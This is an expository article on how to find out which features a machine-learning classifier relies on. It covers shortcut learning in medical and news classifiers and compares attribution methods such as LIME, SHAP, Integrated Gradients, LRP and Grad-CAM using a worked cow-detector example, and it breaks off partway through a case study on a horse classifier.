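# What a Classifier Relies On: Explaining Machine Learning Decisions and Why It Is Hard

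## What it means to ask what a classifier relies on

A classifier is a computer model that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, to one of several classes. Hospitals try out classifiers that sort skin lesions into benign and malignant, and researchers build others that sort news articles into real and fake. A classifier can give the right answer for a reason its makers never intended. If most photographs of cows show them on grass, a model can score well by recognising the grass, but may miss a cow on a beach. A feature is any property of the input that a model can use, from the brightness of a single pixel to "grass in the background". Context is everything in the input other than the object or fact the classifier is supposed to judge.

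Finding out which features a trained model relied on is hard, partly because nobody wrote the rules it follows and partly because "relied on" can mean several things.

### Where the rules come from

In supervised learning, the usual way to build a classifier, developers collect examples and attach the correct answer, or label, to each. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, describe the procedure for neural networks, which are large mathematical functions built up from many small connected units called neurons. The developers choose the layout of the network but leave open the strengths of the connections, its weights. Each setting w of the weights gives a different function f_w from inputs to labels. A loss function L measures how far a prediction lies from the true label, for instance as the squared difference between the two. Training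 then searches for weights that make the average loss over the n training examples small:

average loss = (1/n) · [L(f_w(x₁), y₁) + … + L(f_w(xₙ), yₙ)]

Here x₁ is the first example and y₁ is its label. The search starts from some initial weights and changes them in small steps, each of which should lower the average. The developers then try the model on a test set, made up of examples they kept out of training. If it does well, they usually put it to use.

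Nothing in the formula refers to the reason for an answer. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) illustrates this with a model that separates waterbirds from landbirds. The model receives labeled pictures but no information about what makes a bird a waterbird. If the water in the background is easier to detect than the bird's anatomy, the model tends to learn to rely on the water. After training, the developers have a long list of numbers, and as Stein and Raidl put it, we do not know which real-world patterns the resulting function encodes.

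The water in this example is a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in data where the two are no longer linked. Whether a feature counts as a shortcut depends on the task. Steinmann and colleagues point out that someone who wanted to sort birds by habitat would want the model to use the background. A model that gives right answers by using a shortcut is called a Clever Hans predictor, after a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions but was reading the faces of the people who asked them.

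A test set usually cannot reveal that a classifier relies on a shortcut, because developers tend to split one collection of data into training and test parts, and the shortcut works equally well in both. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) illustrates this with a toy collection of pictures of stars and moons. A model could tell them apart by shape, by counting white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position in the picture, which happened to correlate with the category. All three rules pass a test drawn from the same collection. A simple network trained on these pictures learned the position rule. Only test pictures that differ systematically from the training data, for example with the sizes of the objects shuffled, can show which rule a model has learned.

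The same thing happens with real data and very high scores. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) examines a popular collection of real and fake news in which all the real articles come from a single news agency. The agency's name appears in 99.2% of the real articles and almost none of the fake ones. Removing the name, the topic labels and the duplicate articles barely hurt a simple word-counting classifier, since it could still recognise the agency's house style. A more powerful language model reached an F1 score of 0.9995, where 1 is perfect, on held-out articles from the collection. Verma then tested the models on LIAR, an independent collection of fact-checked political claims, where their AUC was between 0.54 and 0.57. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. The score on the original collection did not reveal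 this weakness, though some of the drop may come from LIAR containing short claims instead of articles.

### The tank detector that probably never existed

Teachers and journalists have long illustrated the danger with a story about tanks. In the version that Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus published in 1992, the army trained a network to spot tanks partly hidden in woods. The network did well, even on photographs that the researchers had held back from training, but it failed completely on new pictures they took in the same woods. Somebody eventually noticed that the original pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones instead of detecting tanks.

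*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an investigation by the essayist Gwern Branwen, collects dozens of tellings and finds no original source for any of them. The tellings that cite a source cite only other recent tellings. The versions differ on almost every detail, including the decade, the army, whether the photographs came from the air or the ground, and whether the giveaway was cloud, shadow, time of day or how the film was developed. Defense One's *Neural nets find niche* has the tanks under cloud and the empty woods under blue sky, the reverse of the Dreyfus version, and says the story might be apocryphal.

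The story may have begun with a comment by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who claims to be its origin in an email reproduced in the LessWrong post *machine learning and unintended consequences*. Fredkin recalled attending a talk in Los Angeles about half a century earlier on a network that detected tanks, and suggesting from the audience that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He does not mention anyone checking. Branwen thinks the talk may have been about work that Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall published in 1964. Kanal later remembered that project as a success, good enough for the Army to classify the final reports, and the group's preparatory studies describe a processing step that removes absolute brightness from the images. If this was the project, its network was unlikely to have confused brightness with the presence of tanks.

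Missing records don't prove that nothing of the kind happened, especially when the work was secret. But Branwen's conclusion, that the story probably began as a question and was later retold as fact, fits the evidence better than any other proposed explanation. The same essay describes a true case that resembles the legend. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich had students photograph 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time. The bubbles in the alcohol differed from day to day, and the classifier learned to tell the classes apart by their bubbles.

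Branwen also argues that faulty data of this sort is less common and less serious than the legend suggests. That may be right for everyday photographs, but medical images give more cause for concern.

### Three shortcuts in medical images

Many researchers train skin-cancer classifiers on the public ISIC archive, where some images show a coloured calibration patch beside the lesion. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, found patches in 46% of the benign images and in none of the malignant ones. They trained a standard network on the archive and then edited the test images. Pasting a patch next to malignant lesions changed the network's prediction from "malignant" to "benign" for 69.5% of them, reducing the share of cancers it detected from 88.6% to 19.1%. Replacing the patches in benign images with artificial skin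 had a smaller effect, changing the prediction to "malignant" for 21.1% of those images. The network had apparently also learned other signs of a benign lesion.

The team then trained a second network on a version of the archive without patches, so it could not have learned to associate patches with benign lesions. Pasting in a patch still caused the network to switch its classification from malignant to benign for 33.5% of the malignant images. Covering the same spot with artificial skin had no comparable effect, so hiding something important in the image does not fully explain the change. Nauta and colleagues suspect that the patches were too unlike anything in the training data for the output to be reliable.

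For hip fractures the shortcut came from the way hospitals work. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables*, used some 23,500 X-rays from a New York hospital system. Their models could identify the scanner model from the image perfectly (AUC 1.00) and detected fractures moderately well (0.78). To see where the 0.78 came from, the team assembled test sets in which the patients with and without fractures were increasingly alike:

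| What the two groups had in common | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also scanner, department and other hospital variables | 0.52 |

In the last row, the model does no better than chance. It had been predicting fractures from the kind of patient and the kind of visit, and adjusting for age and sex alone would have missed this. The result does not hold for every fracture detector. Badgeley and colleagues tested an Australian model the same way, and its score stayed at 0.99. That model used sharper images and first zoomed in on the hip joint, though its data also had fewer variables to match on.

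How much the shortcut matters depends on who uses the output. Badgeley and colleagues argue that a system working alone may as well use such information. But a radiologist who combines the model's score with the patient's age and symptoms may count the same evidence twice, because the score can already reflect that information. In their simulation, combining the image score with patient data as if the two were independent gave an AUC of 0.84, against 0.86 for a model that accounted for the overlap, a small loss that a doctor has no way of noticing.

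In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) controlled the strength of a shortcut in their training data. Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into tissue and records the resulting sound, which allows doctors to map blood oxygen. A network could tell two scanners of the same make and model apart without error, even after the team had corrected the known defects in the images. The team then trained classifiers for peripheral artery disease on data in which scanner and diagnosis were linked to varying degrees. With a moderate link, the classifier did well only on test data with the same link or a stronger one. With a perfect link, its output depended only on the scanner. With no link, its performance was stable on every test set, even though the images still contained the scanner fingerprints. A classifier therefore may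 not use a feature even when a network can detect it.

### Four meanings of "attends to"

People who say that a model "attends to X" or "looks at X" may mean any of four things.

- The output changes if X changes. This can be true of a feature the model never learned to use, as with the patches that upset the second skin-cancer network.
- X contributes to the output relative to some reference. Suppose a loan model adds up weighted features and the reference is the average applicant: for someone with exactly average income, income contributes nothing, yet a pay cut would still lower the score.
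- X carries information about the label that the model learned to exploit. This can be true even where removing X leaves a particular verdict alone, as it did for nearly four in five of the benign images with a patch.
- Something inside the model represents or weights X. A part of the network can respond strongly to X while the output hardly depends on that part.

How much a classifier appears to rely on a feature depends on whether "output" means the predicted probability or the final diagnosis. When Nauta and colleagues painted out the patches, the predicted probability moved towards "malignant" in 99.7% of the benign images, but the diagnosis changed in only 21.1%. Someone who looks at probabilities will therefore report near-universal reliance on the patch, much more than someone who looks at diagnoses.

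In the skin images too, what a network represents differs from what its output depends on. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, found neurons in a network's last layer that respond mainly to the coloured patch, and cut their connections to the output. Accuracy on malignant images with a patch, the group the model handled worst, rose only from 0.37 to 0.40. Other neurons respond to the patch in some images and to the lesion in others, which probably explains why removing these connections helped so little. The name "attention weights", given to numbers that some networks compute internally, can cause a similar confusion.

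### Kinds of explanation, and five views

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's decision, produced by a separate procedure after training. An interpretable model needs no such procedure because it is simple enough for a person to follow its actual calculation. The boundary between the two is not always sharp. Verma's word-counting classifier assigns one weight to each word or pair of words. Anyone can look up these weights, but there are up to 50,000 of them. After Verma deleted the 1,000 single words with the highest weights, the F1 score was still 0.926, so no short list of words accounted for the classifier's performance.

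Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model does, as opposed to how convincing it looks. An explanation can cover a single decision (a local explanation) or the whole model's behaviour (a global one). Nauta and colleagues wanted a global explanation, so they measured the effect of patches across the whole test set, without having to study pictures one by one. To do this, they had to know about the patches beforehand and be able to cut them out.

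Researchers hold five main views on how to find out what a model relied on. Some would score each part of the input by how much it influenced the decision, and can cite a horse classifier that turned out to rely on a copyright watermark. Others reply that the only way to find out is to change the input and see whether the output changes. A third group would avoid the problem in high-stakes cases by using models that people can read, while a fourth looks for the answer inside the network. A fifth group thinks validation, which means testing how the model performs under the conditions where people will use it, matters more than explanation.

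These camps disagree about whether a highlighted region shows what the model learned, and about how much can be concluded from the explanation of one decision. They also disagree about whether explanations can find a shortcut that nobody suspected, which the patch experiment did not attempt. A separate question, partly a legal one, is what an institution that uses a model to judge people must tell them.

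## The view that scores on the input answer the question

The most prominent way to explain a single decision is to score each feature of the input for its part in that decision. A set of such scores is called an attribution. For images, researchers usually draw the scores as bright and dark regions over the picture, called a heatmap or saliency map. Proponents hold that one can divide any classifier's output among the features of its input, much as guests split a restaurant bill, without changing the model.

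Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, argue for this view with an imagined medical model that predicts flu. The explanation lists the patient's sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the lack of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can compare this list with what she knows about flu and decide whether to trust the model. Ribeiro and colleagues want a black-box method, which needs only the model's inputs and outputs, because many of the best classifiers are not readable and because such a method also lets a developer compare quite different kinds of models.

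*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) notes that post-hoc methods are also appealing because they apply to any model, so nobody has to sacrifice accuracy to get an explanation. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) reports the loss of accuracy for one image network. An earlier heatmap technique worked only on networks with a particular final stage, and rebuilding the network to suit it raised the error rate on a standard photograph test from 30.4% to 33.4%. Grad-CAM didn't require changing the network, so the error rate stayed the same.

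### A cow detector with two inputs

The methods differ in how they compute the scores, and a very small classifier is enough to show the differences. Suppose a cow detector receives two features. The object o is 1 if there is a cow in the picture and 0 if there isn't, and b is 1 if there is grass in the background. Its output, the confidence that the picture shows a cow, is

f = 0.05 + 0.25o + 0.10b + 0.55ob

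| Scene | o | b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither cow nor grass | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Grass only | 0 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Cow only | 1 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Cow on grass | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |

The detector clearly relies on grass, since it gives a cow on grass a score of 0.95 but a cow on a beach only 0.30. It is harder to say how much of the 0.95 is due to the grass. That score is 0.90 higher than the score for an empty scene. The cow alone adds 0.25 and the grass alone adds 0.10, but the remaining 0.55 appears only when both are present.

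### Removing a piece or nudging it

The simplest method is occlusion, which means covering part of the input, running the model again and recording how far the output falls. Google PAIR's *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency* demonstrates it on a classifier trained on pictures in which every cat had a watermark in the corner. Covering the bottom left corner of a cat picture with a black box makes this classifier predict a dog. A program can produce a heatmap by moving the box across the whole picture and colouring each position by how much the output changes.

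For the cow on grass, removing the grass lowers the output from 0.95 to 0.30, so the grass scores 0.65. Removing the cow lowers it to 0.15, so the cow scores 0.80. Both scores are correct, but they add up to 1.45, more than the 0.90 to be explained, because each score includes the full 0.55 that depends on the cow and grass appearing together. Adding only grass to an empty scene raises the output by 0.10, and adding only a cow raises it by 0.25. These add up to just 0.35 because neither includes the joint part.

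Occlusion can also miss a feature. When Google PAIR used smaller boxes, the heatmap for the watermark classifier no longer highlighted the corner, because hiding one small box leaves the rest of the watermark in view. One could hide several boxes at once, but the number of combinations soon becomes enormous, and even hiding single boxes requires running the model again for each position.

Gradient methods take much less computation. The gradient with respect to a feature is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes by a tiny amount, and one backward pass through a network computes it for every pixel. If o and b can take values between 0 and 1, as when a picture fades in, the gradient for grass is 0.10 + 0.55o. When the cow is fully visible (o = 1), the gradient is 0.65, the same as the occlusion score, because this detector's output rises in a straight line as the grass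 fades in.

In most networks, the output does not rise in a straight line as a feature increases. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-feature example in which the output climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though the output depends only on x. The zero correctly describes the effect of tiny changes to x, but it does not explain why the output is 1 and not 0, which is usually what people who look at heatmaps want to know.

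### Fitting a simple model around one decision

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, is the method that Ribeiro and colleagues proposed. It replaces the classifier, in the neighbourhood of one input, with a model simple enough to read:

1. Divide the input into pieces that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar neighbouring pixels (superpixels).
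2. Make many copies of the input, each with a random selection of pieces missing. In an image, the missing patches turn grey.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record the output.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts these outputs from which pieces are present, counting copies close to the original more heavily. The weights of the linear model are the scores.

LIME fits a linear model g that uses at most a set number of pieces and keeps the sum of π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² over the copies z small. The factor π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between the copy and the original grows, and σ sets how fast it shrinks.

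The cow on grass has only four copies, counting the original. Suppose the original has weight 1, each copy with one piece missing has weight 1/4, and the copy with both missing has weight 1/16. The best linear model then gives the grass 0.54 and the cow 0.69. With equal weights for all four copies, the grass would get 0.375, and with a very narrow neighbourhood its score would approach 0.65. The user can therefore move the grass score across this range by changing σ, without any change to the detector.

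The linear model approximates the detector well only near the original image. With the first set of weights, it predicts 0.93 for the cow on grass, where the detector outputs 0.95, but −0.30 for the empty scene, where the detector outputs 0.05. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They ask only that the explanation match the classifier near the input, and they suggest measuring the match on the altered copies and showing it to the user. They also point out that no set of patches can explain some behaviour. If a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no single patch is responsible, because the tone covers the whole image.

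How the image is divided into pieces matters as much as the fit. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026), a study of LIME on scanned documents, treats segmentation as a separate step because it determines which regions can receive scores. If a program puts the cow's legs and the grass into one patch, LIME cannot score them separately, however many copies it makes.

### Shapley values and the axioms behind them

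In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley studied how to divide the winnings of a team among its members when what each contributes depends on who else is playing. His solution carries over to features. Imagine the features arriving one after another in a random order, and credit each with the change in output when it arrives. The average over all orders is its Shapley value:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

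Here d is the number of features, the sum runs over every set S of features that does not include i, and |S| is the size of S. The term v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the features in S arrive before i.

Two features can be added in two orders. If the grass comes first, it adds 0.10 to an empty scene, and if it comes second, it adds 0.65 to a scene with a cow. The Shapley value of the grass is therefore (0.10 + 0.65)/2 = 0.375, and that of the cow is (0.25 + 0.80)/2 = 0.525, for a total of 0.90.

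The defence of this average rests on axioms, properties that any reasonable division should have. Four of them suffice:

- Completeness. The scores add up to the output minus the output at the starting point.
- Linearity. If a model is a weighted sum of two models, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Dummy. A feature that never changes the output scores zero.
- Symmetry. Two features that play the same role score the same.

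Shapley proved that only one division has all four properties, and the cow detector illustrates why. By linearity, we can divide the three terms 0.25o, 0.10b and 0.55ob separately. The first does not depend on the grass, so by the dummy axiom and completeness the cow gets all 0.25. Likewise, the grass gets all 0.10 from the second. The cow and the grass play identical roles in the third term, so by symmetry and completeness each gets 0.275. The grass therefore gets 0.10 + 0.275 = 0.375 in total.

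Each axiom has a practical justification. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that completeness makes the size and sign of a score meaningful. Without it, scores could only rank features. According to *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022), linearity is useful when several models' outputs are combined by voting, because the explanation of the combined output is then the weighted sum of the explanations for each model. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they found that experiments could not settle which method was best. When an explanation looked wrong, they could not tell whether the cause was the method, odd behavior by the model or the model's response to the altered test images.

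The equal split of the 0.55 comes from the symmetry axiom, not from anything one could measure in the detector.

No experiment on the classifier would show that half of the joint part belongs to the grass. The axioms also don't guarantee that the scores are useful for a given purpose. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that scores satisfying completeness and linearity can be no better than guessing at predicting how a model responds to a change.

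### From Shapley values to SHAP

Applying Shapley's formula to a classifier requires defining its output when a feature is "absent", since most models cannot run with an input missing. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) defines v(S) as the model's expected output when one knows only the features in S. The resulting scores are called SHAP values, from "Shapley additive explanations". For a linear model with independent features, a feature's score is its weight times the difference between its value and its average, which is why an average income contributed nothing in the earlier loan example.

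Lundberg and Lee also showed that six existing methods, including LIME, produce explanations of the same form: a constant plus one score for each feature present. Among explanations of this form, only the Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The constant and the scores must add up to the output, absent features must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. LIME with its usual weights breaks at least one of these conditions, but Lundberg and Lee found other weights for which its regression returns the Shapley values exactly. These weights force the linear model to match the classifier on the full input and on the empty one. In the cow example, the linear model must output 0.95 and 0.05 on those two inputs, and the best fit that does so has scores of 0.375 and 0.525.

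The main practical obstacle is the amount of computation, because the formula needs the model's output for all 2^d combinations of d features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, puts the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 features. Models built from decision trees are an exception, because a faster algorithm can exploit their structure. For other models, programs estimate the values from a random sample of combinations.

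### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed Integrated Gradients to repair the flat-gradient problem at a lower cost than Shapley values. One chooses a baseline x′, a reference input such as a black image, and fades gradually from it to the actual input x. At each step one computes the gradient, and at the end one averages the gradients and multiplies by how far the feature has moved:

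IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the one-feature example with the flat stretch, the average includes the part where the output was still rising, so x receives the full score of 1.

For the cow detector, the baseline is the empty scene, and the cow and grass fade in together. When both have reached α, the gradient for grass is 0.10 + 0.55α. Its average over the whole fade is 0.10 + 0.275 = 0.375, which equals the Shapley value for grass. The same calculation gives 0.525 for the cow.

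The two methods can give different results, as in Sundararajan and colleagues' example of a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first number, because it is the smaller one throughout the fade from baseline to input. Shapley's method gives half to each, because the output rises only once both numbers have replaced their baseline values. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other", and their case for Integrated Gradients is partly practical. It needs between 20 and 300 runs of the network, whereas Shapley's method needs 10,000 for a single random ordering of the pixels in a 100-by-100 image. It also avoids images that combine some pixels from the input with others from the baseline, which may be unlike anything in the training data,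 although a half-faded photograph can be unlike the training data too.

They argue on theoretical grounds that many paths lead from the baseline to the input, and every path gives scores that are complete and linear. The straight path, on which all features fade in at the same rate, is the only single path that always treats symmetrical features alike.

### Passing the output back through the network

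Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts from the output and works backwards. The output neuron begins with a relevance equal to the output. Each neuron then hands its relevance down to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed, until all of it reaches the input. In the basic rule, neuron i in the lower layer receives

Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ ) · Rⱼ

where zᵢⱼ is the activity of neuron i multiplied by the weight of its connection to neuron j. The total stays the same from layer to layer, apart from any share that goes to constants. Other versions of the rule add a small number to the denominator to avoid dividing by nearly zero, or favour positive contributions.

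Sundararajan and colleagues object that the result can depend on how a network is wired as well as on what it computes. The cow detector shows how this can happen. For values of 0 and 1, the product ob equals the smaller of o and b, and a network can compute the smaller of two numbers in more than one way. Write ReLU(x) for the common operation that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. Two possible networks are:

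- 0.05 + 0.80o + 0.10b − 0.55 · ReLU(o − b)
- 0.05 + 0.25o + 0.65b − 0.55 · ReLU(b − o)

The two networks give the same output for every input. For a cow on grass, the ReLU term is 0 in both and receives no relevance. Leaving the constant aside, LRP gives the grass 0.10 in the first network and 0.65 in the second. Whether this is a defect depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know how the output depends on the picture should not get different answers for networks that behave identically, but someone studying the internal calculation might want to see the difference. Sarpong and Commey consider LRP independent of the wiring only for certain rules and types of network.

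Grad-CAM, the technique of Selvaraju and colleagues, stops at the last layer of an image network that still keeps track of position. This layer consists of many feature maps, small grids that each record where in the picture some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of a map and averages these gradients into one weight for the map. It then adds up the maps, each multiplied by its weight, and sets negative values to zero:

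heatmap = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ ), where αₖ is the average of ∂(class score)/∂Aᵏ over all cells of map Aᵏ

Suppose the cow detector had one map that responds to cows and another that responds to grass, each with a value of 1 in the right place, and computed o and b by adding up the cells. The weights would be 0.80 and 0.65, and the heatmap would show these values over the cow and the grass. Like occlusion scores, they do not add up to 0.90. Selvaraju and colleagues found that their heatmaps were very similar to occlusion maps and needed far less computation. The heatmaps lack detail because the grid in the networks they used was only 14 cells wide. They also do not show regions that count against the class.

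### Compared with what?

Now suppose the baseline for the cow on grass is an empty meadow instead of an empty scene. The grass is the same in both pictures, so it scores 0. The cow gets the entire difference in output, 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both give these scores.

| Question about the cow on grass | Grass | Cow |
|---|---|---|
| How far does the output fall if only this piece goes? | 0.65 | 0.80 |
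| How much would this piece add to an empty scene? | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| How much does it add on average, if cow and grass arrive in random order? | 0.375 | 0.525 |
| How much does it account for in comparison with an empty meadow? | 0 | 0.80 |

The first three grass scores all have the form 0.10 + 0.55p, where p is the weight given to scenes that contain the cow. The value of p is 1 for removal, 0 for the empty scene and 1/2 for the Shapley value. It was 0.8 in the LIME calculation with the narrower neighbourhood. The detector determines 0.10 and 0.55, but the person who asks for the explanation chooses p, usually by choosing a method. The grass score of zero comes from using a meadow as the baseline. Every scene the method uses then contains grass, so the score cannot reflect any reliance on grass. Someone who saw only that score might conclude that the detector ignores the background.

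Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline at which the model's output is near zero, and for image classifiers they suggest a black picture. This helps but doesn't settle the choice, because the detector's output for an empty meadow is 0.15, which is not much higher than 0.05. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients also gives every black pixel a score of zero, because the formula multiplies by the difference between a pixel and its baseline. In a photograph of a black cow on a green field, the blackest parts of the cow get no credit, however the network uses them. Sarpong and Commey advise using blurred or average images instead. They also report a comparison in which an all-zero baseline and an average one could give most features of the same input scores of opposite sign.

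Averaging over many reference pictures avoids having to pick one, but it requires another choice when features occur together. Suppose half of the reference pictures show a cow on grass and the other half show neither. The interventional option keeps the grass and draws the rest of the scene at random from the whole collection, which produces some meadows without cows. The Shapley values are then 0.1875 for the grass and 0.2625 for the cow. The conditional option averages only over reference pictures that have grass. All of those also contain a cow, so the grass gives the same information as the cow, and each gets a value of 0.225.

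The choice matters most for a detector that does not use grass, such as one with the output 0.05 + 0.90o. The interventional score of the grass is then 0, but its conditional score is still 0.225, because grass predicts a cow in the reference pictures and a cow raises the output. The interventional version therefore seems better for finding out what a model relies on. However, it runs the model on combinations that never occur in the data, where the output may mean little. Sarpong and Commey describe a continuing dispute between researchers who recommend the interventional version for almost every purpose and others who prefer the conditional version for managing financial risk. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages but then simplified the calculation by assuming independent features, which in practice produces the interventional version. A program that reports SHAP scores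 may have computed either version.

### Stating the choices, or replacing the average

By 2026 some attribution researchers had given up the idea that a score can be understood apart from its assumptions. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, which they sort into five kinds: what it means for a feature to be absent, the baseline, the path from baseline to input, the way of altering the input, and the quantity that a backward method passes down. If two methods differ on any of the first four, a disagreement between their heatmaps may reflect those choices instead of anything about the model. They don't consider it a failure when a score changes with the baseline, unless researchers hide the baseline or present the score as the only correct one.

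They propose a checklist of ten items that every study should report, including the exact output being explained, how pixels or words were grouped, the baseline, what it means for a feature to be absent, the number of samples and the method's known weaknesses. This makes the view easier to defend but also more limited. A doctor who receives a heatmap with a completed checklist knows which comparison it describes, but she still has to work out whether that is the comparison she needs.

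Another line of work keeps the aim of a single fair division but drops the averaging. Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026), in *Seeing Through Distractions*, are concerned with features that help in some contexts and do harm in others, so that an average hides both effects. They turn to the core, another idea from the theory of games. A division belongs to the core if it pays out exactly the total and gives every group of features at least what that group would achieve alone. Often no division can satisfy every group. The least core then lowers all the demands by the same amount ε, as small as possible:

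x(N) = v(N), and x(S) ≥ v(S) − ε for every group S

Here x(S) is the sum of the scores in the group and N is the set of all features. For the cow on grass, measured from the empty scene, the grass must get at least 0.10, the cow must get at least 0.25, and the two scores must sum to 0.90. Any grass score from 0.10 to 0.65 satisfies these conditions with ε = 0, and the Shapley value is the midpoint of that range. The least core therefore does not determine a unique score here, so a user would need an extra rule to pick one.

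The least core is more useful when a feature can lower a score. Nagarajan and colleagues trained a network to tell dogs, cats and birds apart after adding a red marker to every dog picture and to 30% of the cat pictures. In cat pictures, the marker raised the score for "cat" when most of the image was hidden and lowered it when much of the cat was visible. Shapley values gave the marker more credit than the least core did in most of the 100 cat pictures they examined.

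They found the same pattern in ordinary photographs. In a picture of a stove, adding the fire when most of the stove was already visible lowered the network's score for "stove" from 9.00 to 7.80. The Shapley method still gave the fire 3.60, while the least core gave it 0.85. The network's scores are raw outputs, not probabilities. The team kept only regions whose effect changed from helpful to harmful in this way, so the experiment does not show how common such regions are. The calculation also takes a lot of computation because the number of groups doubles with every added feature, so the team had to use a sample of them.

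Whether the lower score is better depends on what the user wants to know. Nagarajan and colleagues want to credit evidence that remains useful when the rest of the picture is there, such as the frame of the stove. But someone looking for shortcuts would want to know that fire alone pushes the network towards "stove", and a low score for the fire makes this easier to overlook. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest that a large gap between the two scores may be a sign of a shortcut. Their plots of the fire's effect against the amount of other evidence are more informative than either score, because they show where the fire helps and where it hurts.

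## Cases in which heatmaps exposed reliance on context

The best evidence for attribution methods comes from cases in which they helped people find a shortcut. The evidence is stronger when the investigators did not already suspect the shortcut and when they confirmed it by some means other than the heatmap.

### Wolves on snow

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad classifier to test whether explanations would reveal the flaw. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. The team therefore knew that the classifier relied on the background before they showed anyone an explanation.

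The participants, 27 graduate students who had all taken a graduate course in machine learning, did not know that the classifier relied on snow. Each saw ten predictions, all correct except those for a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They answered again after seeing LIME explanations of the same ten pictures. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

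| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the explanations may not account for all of it. Nearly half of the students had already included snow among their guesses, and hearing the same questions twice may have prompted the rest to look harder. A comparison group that saw the pictures twice without explanations would have shown how much of the change was due to the explanations. The shortcut was also easy to find with LIME, since snow fills whole patches of a picture.

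The same paper also describes a shortcut that nobody introduced deliberately. Researchers often use a collection of internet newsgroup posts to train classifiers, for example to separate posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. In many of these posts, the headers and authors' names reveal the correct label. A classifier trained on the original posts scored 94.0% on held-out posts but only 57.3% on web pages about the two subjects. A second classifier, trained after the team had removed many of the misleading words, scored 88.6% on the held-out posts and 69.0% on the web pages. The held-out scores favored the first classifier even though it did worse on the web pages, but most of the crowd workers who compared explanations of the two chose the second.

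Other workers, with no training in machine learning, marked words in the explanations that seemed irrelevant to religion, and the team retrained the worse classifier without those words. New workers then repeated this with the retrained classifiers, for three rounds in all. Each worker spent 3.6 minutes on average, so three people working in turn took about 11 minutes to produce a classifier that did much better on the web pages, which the workers had never heard of. Here too the team knew about the flaw in advance. But Ribeiro and colleagues point out that participants in an earlier study had looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on these posts without noticing the problem, so the explanations probably helped.

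### The horse and the copyright tag

In the best-known case, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found a shortcut they were not looking for. Their paper, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 kinds of object. The older one, a Fisher vector classifier, computes statistics about small image patches, both for the whole picture and for seven parts of it, and feeds them to a linear model. The other was a deep neural network already trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection.

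The measure was average precision, which is high when a model ranks pictures that contain the object above pictures that don't. Over all 20 classes, the deep network scored 72.12 out of 100 and the other model scored 59.99. On horses their scores were nearly the same, at 81.60 and 80.45.

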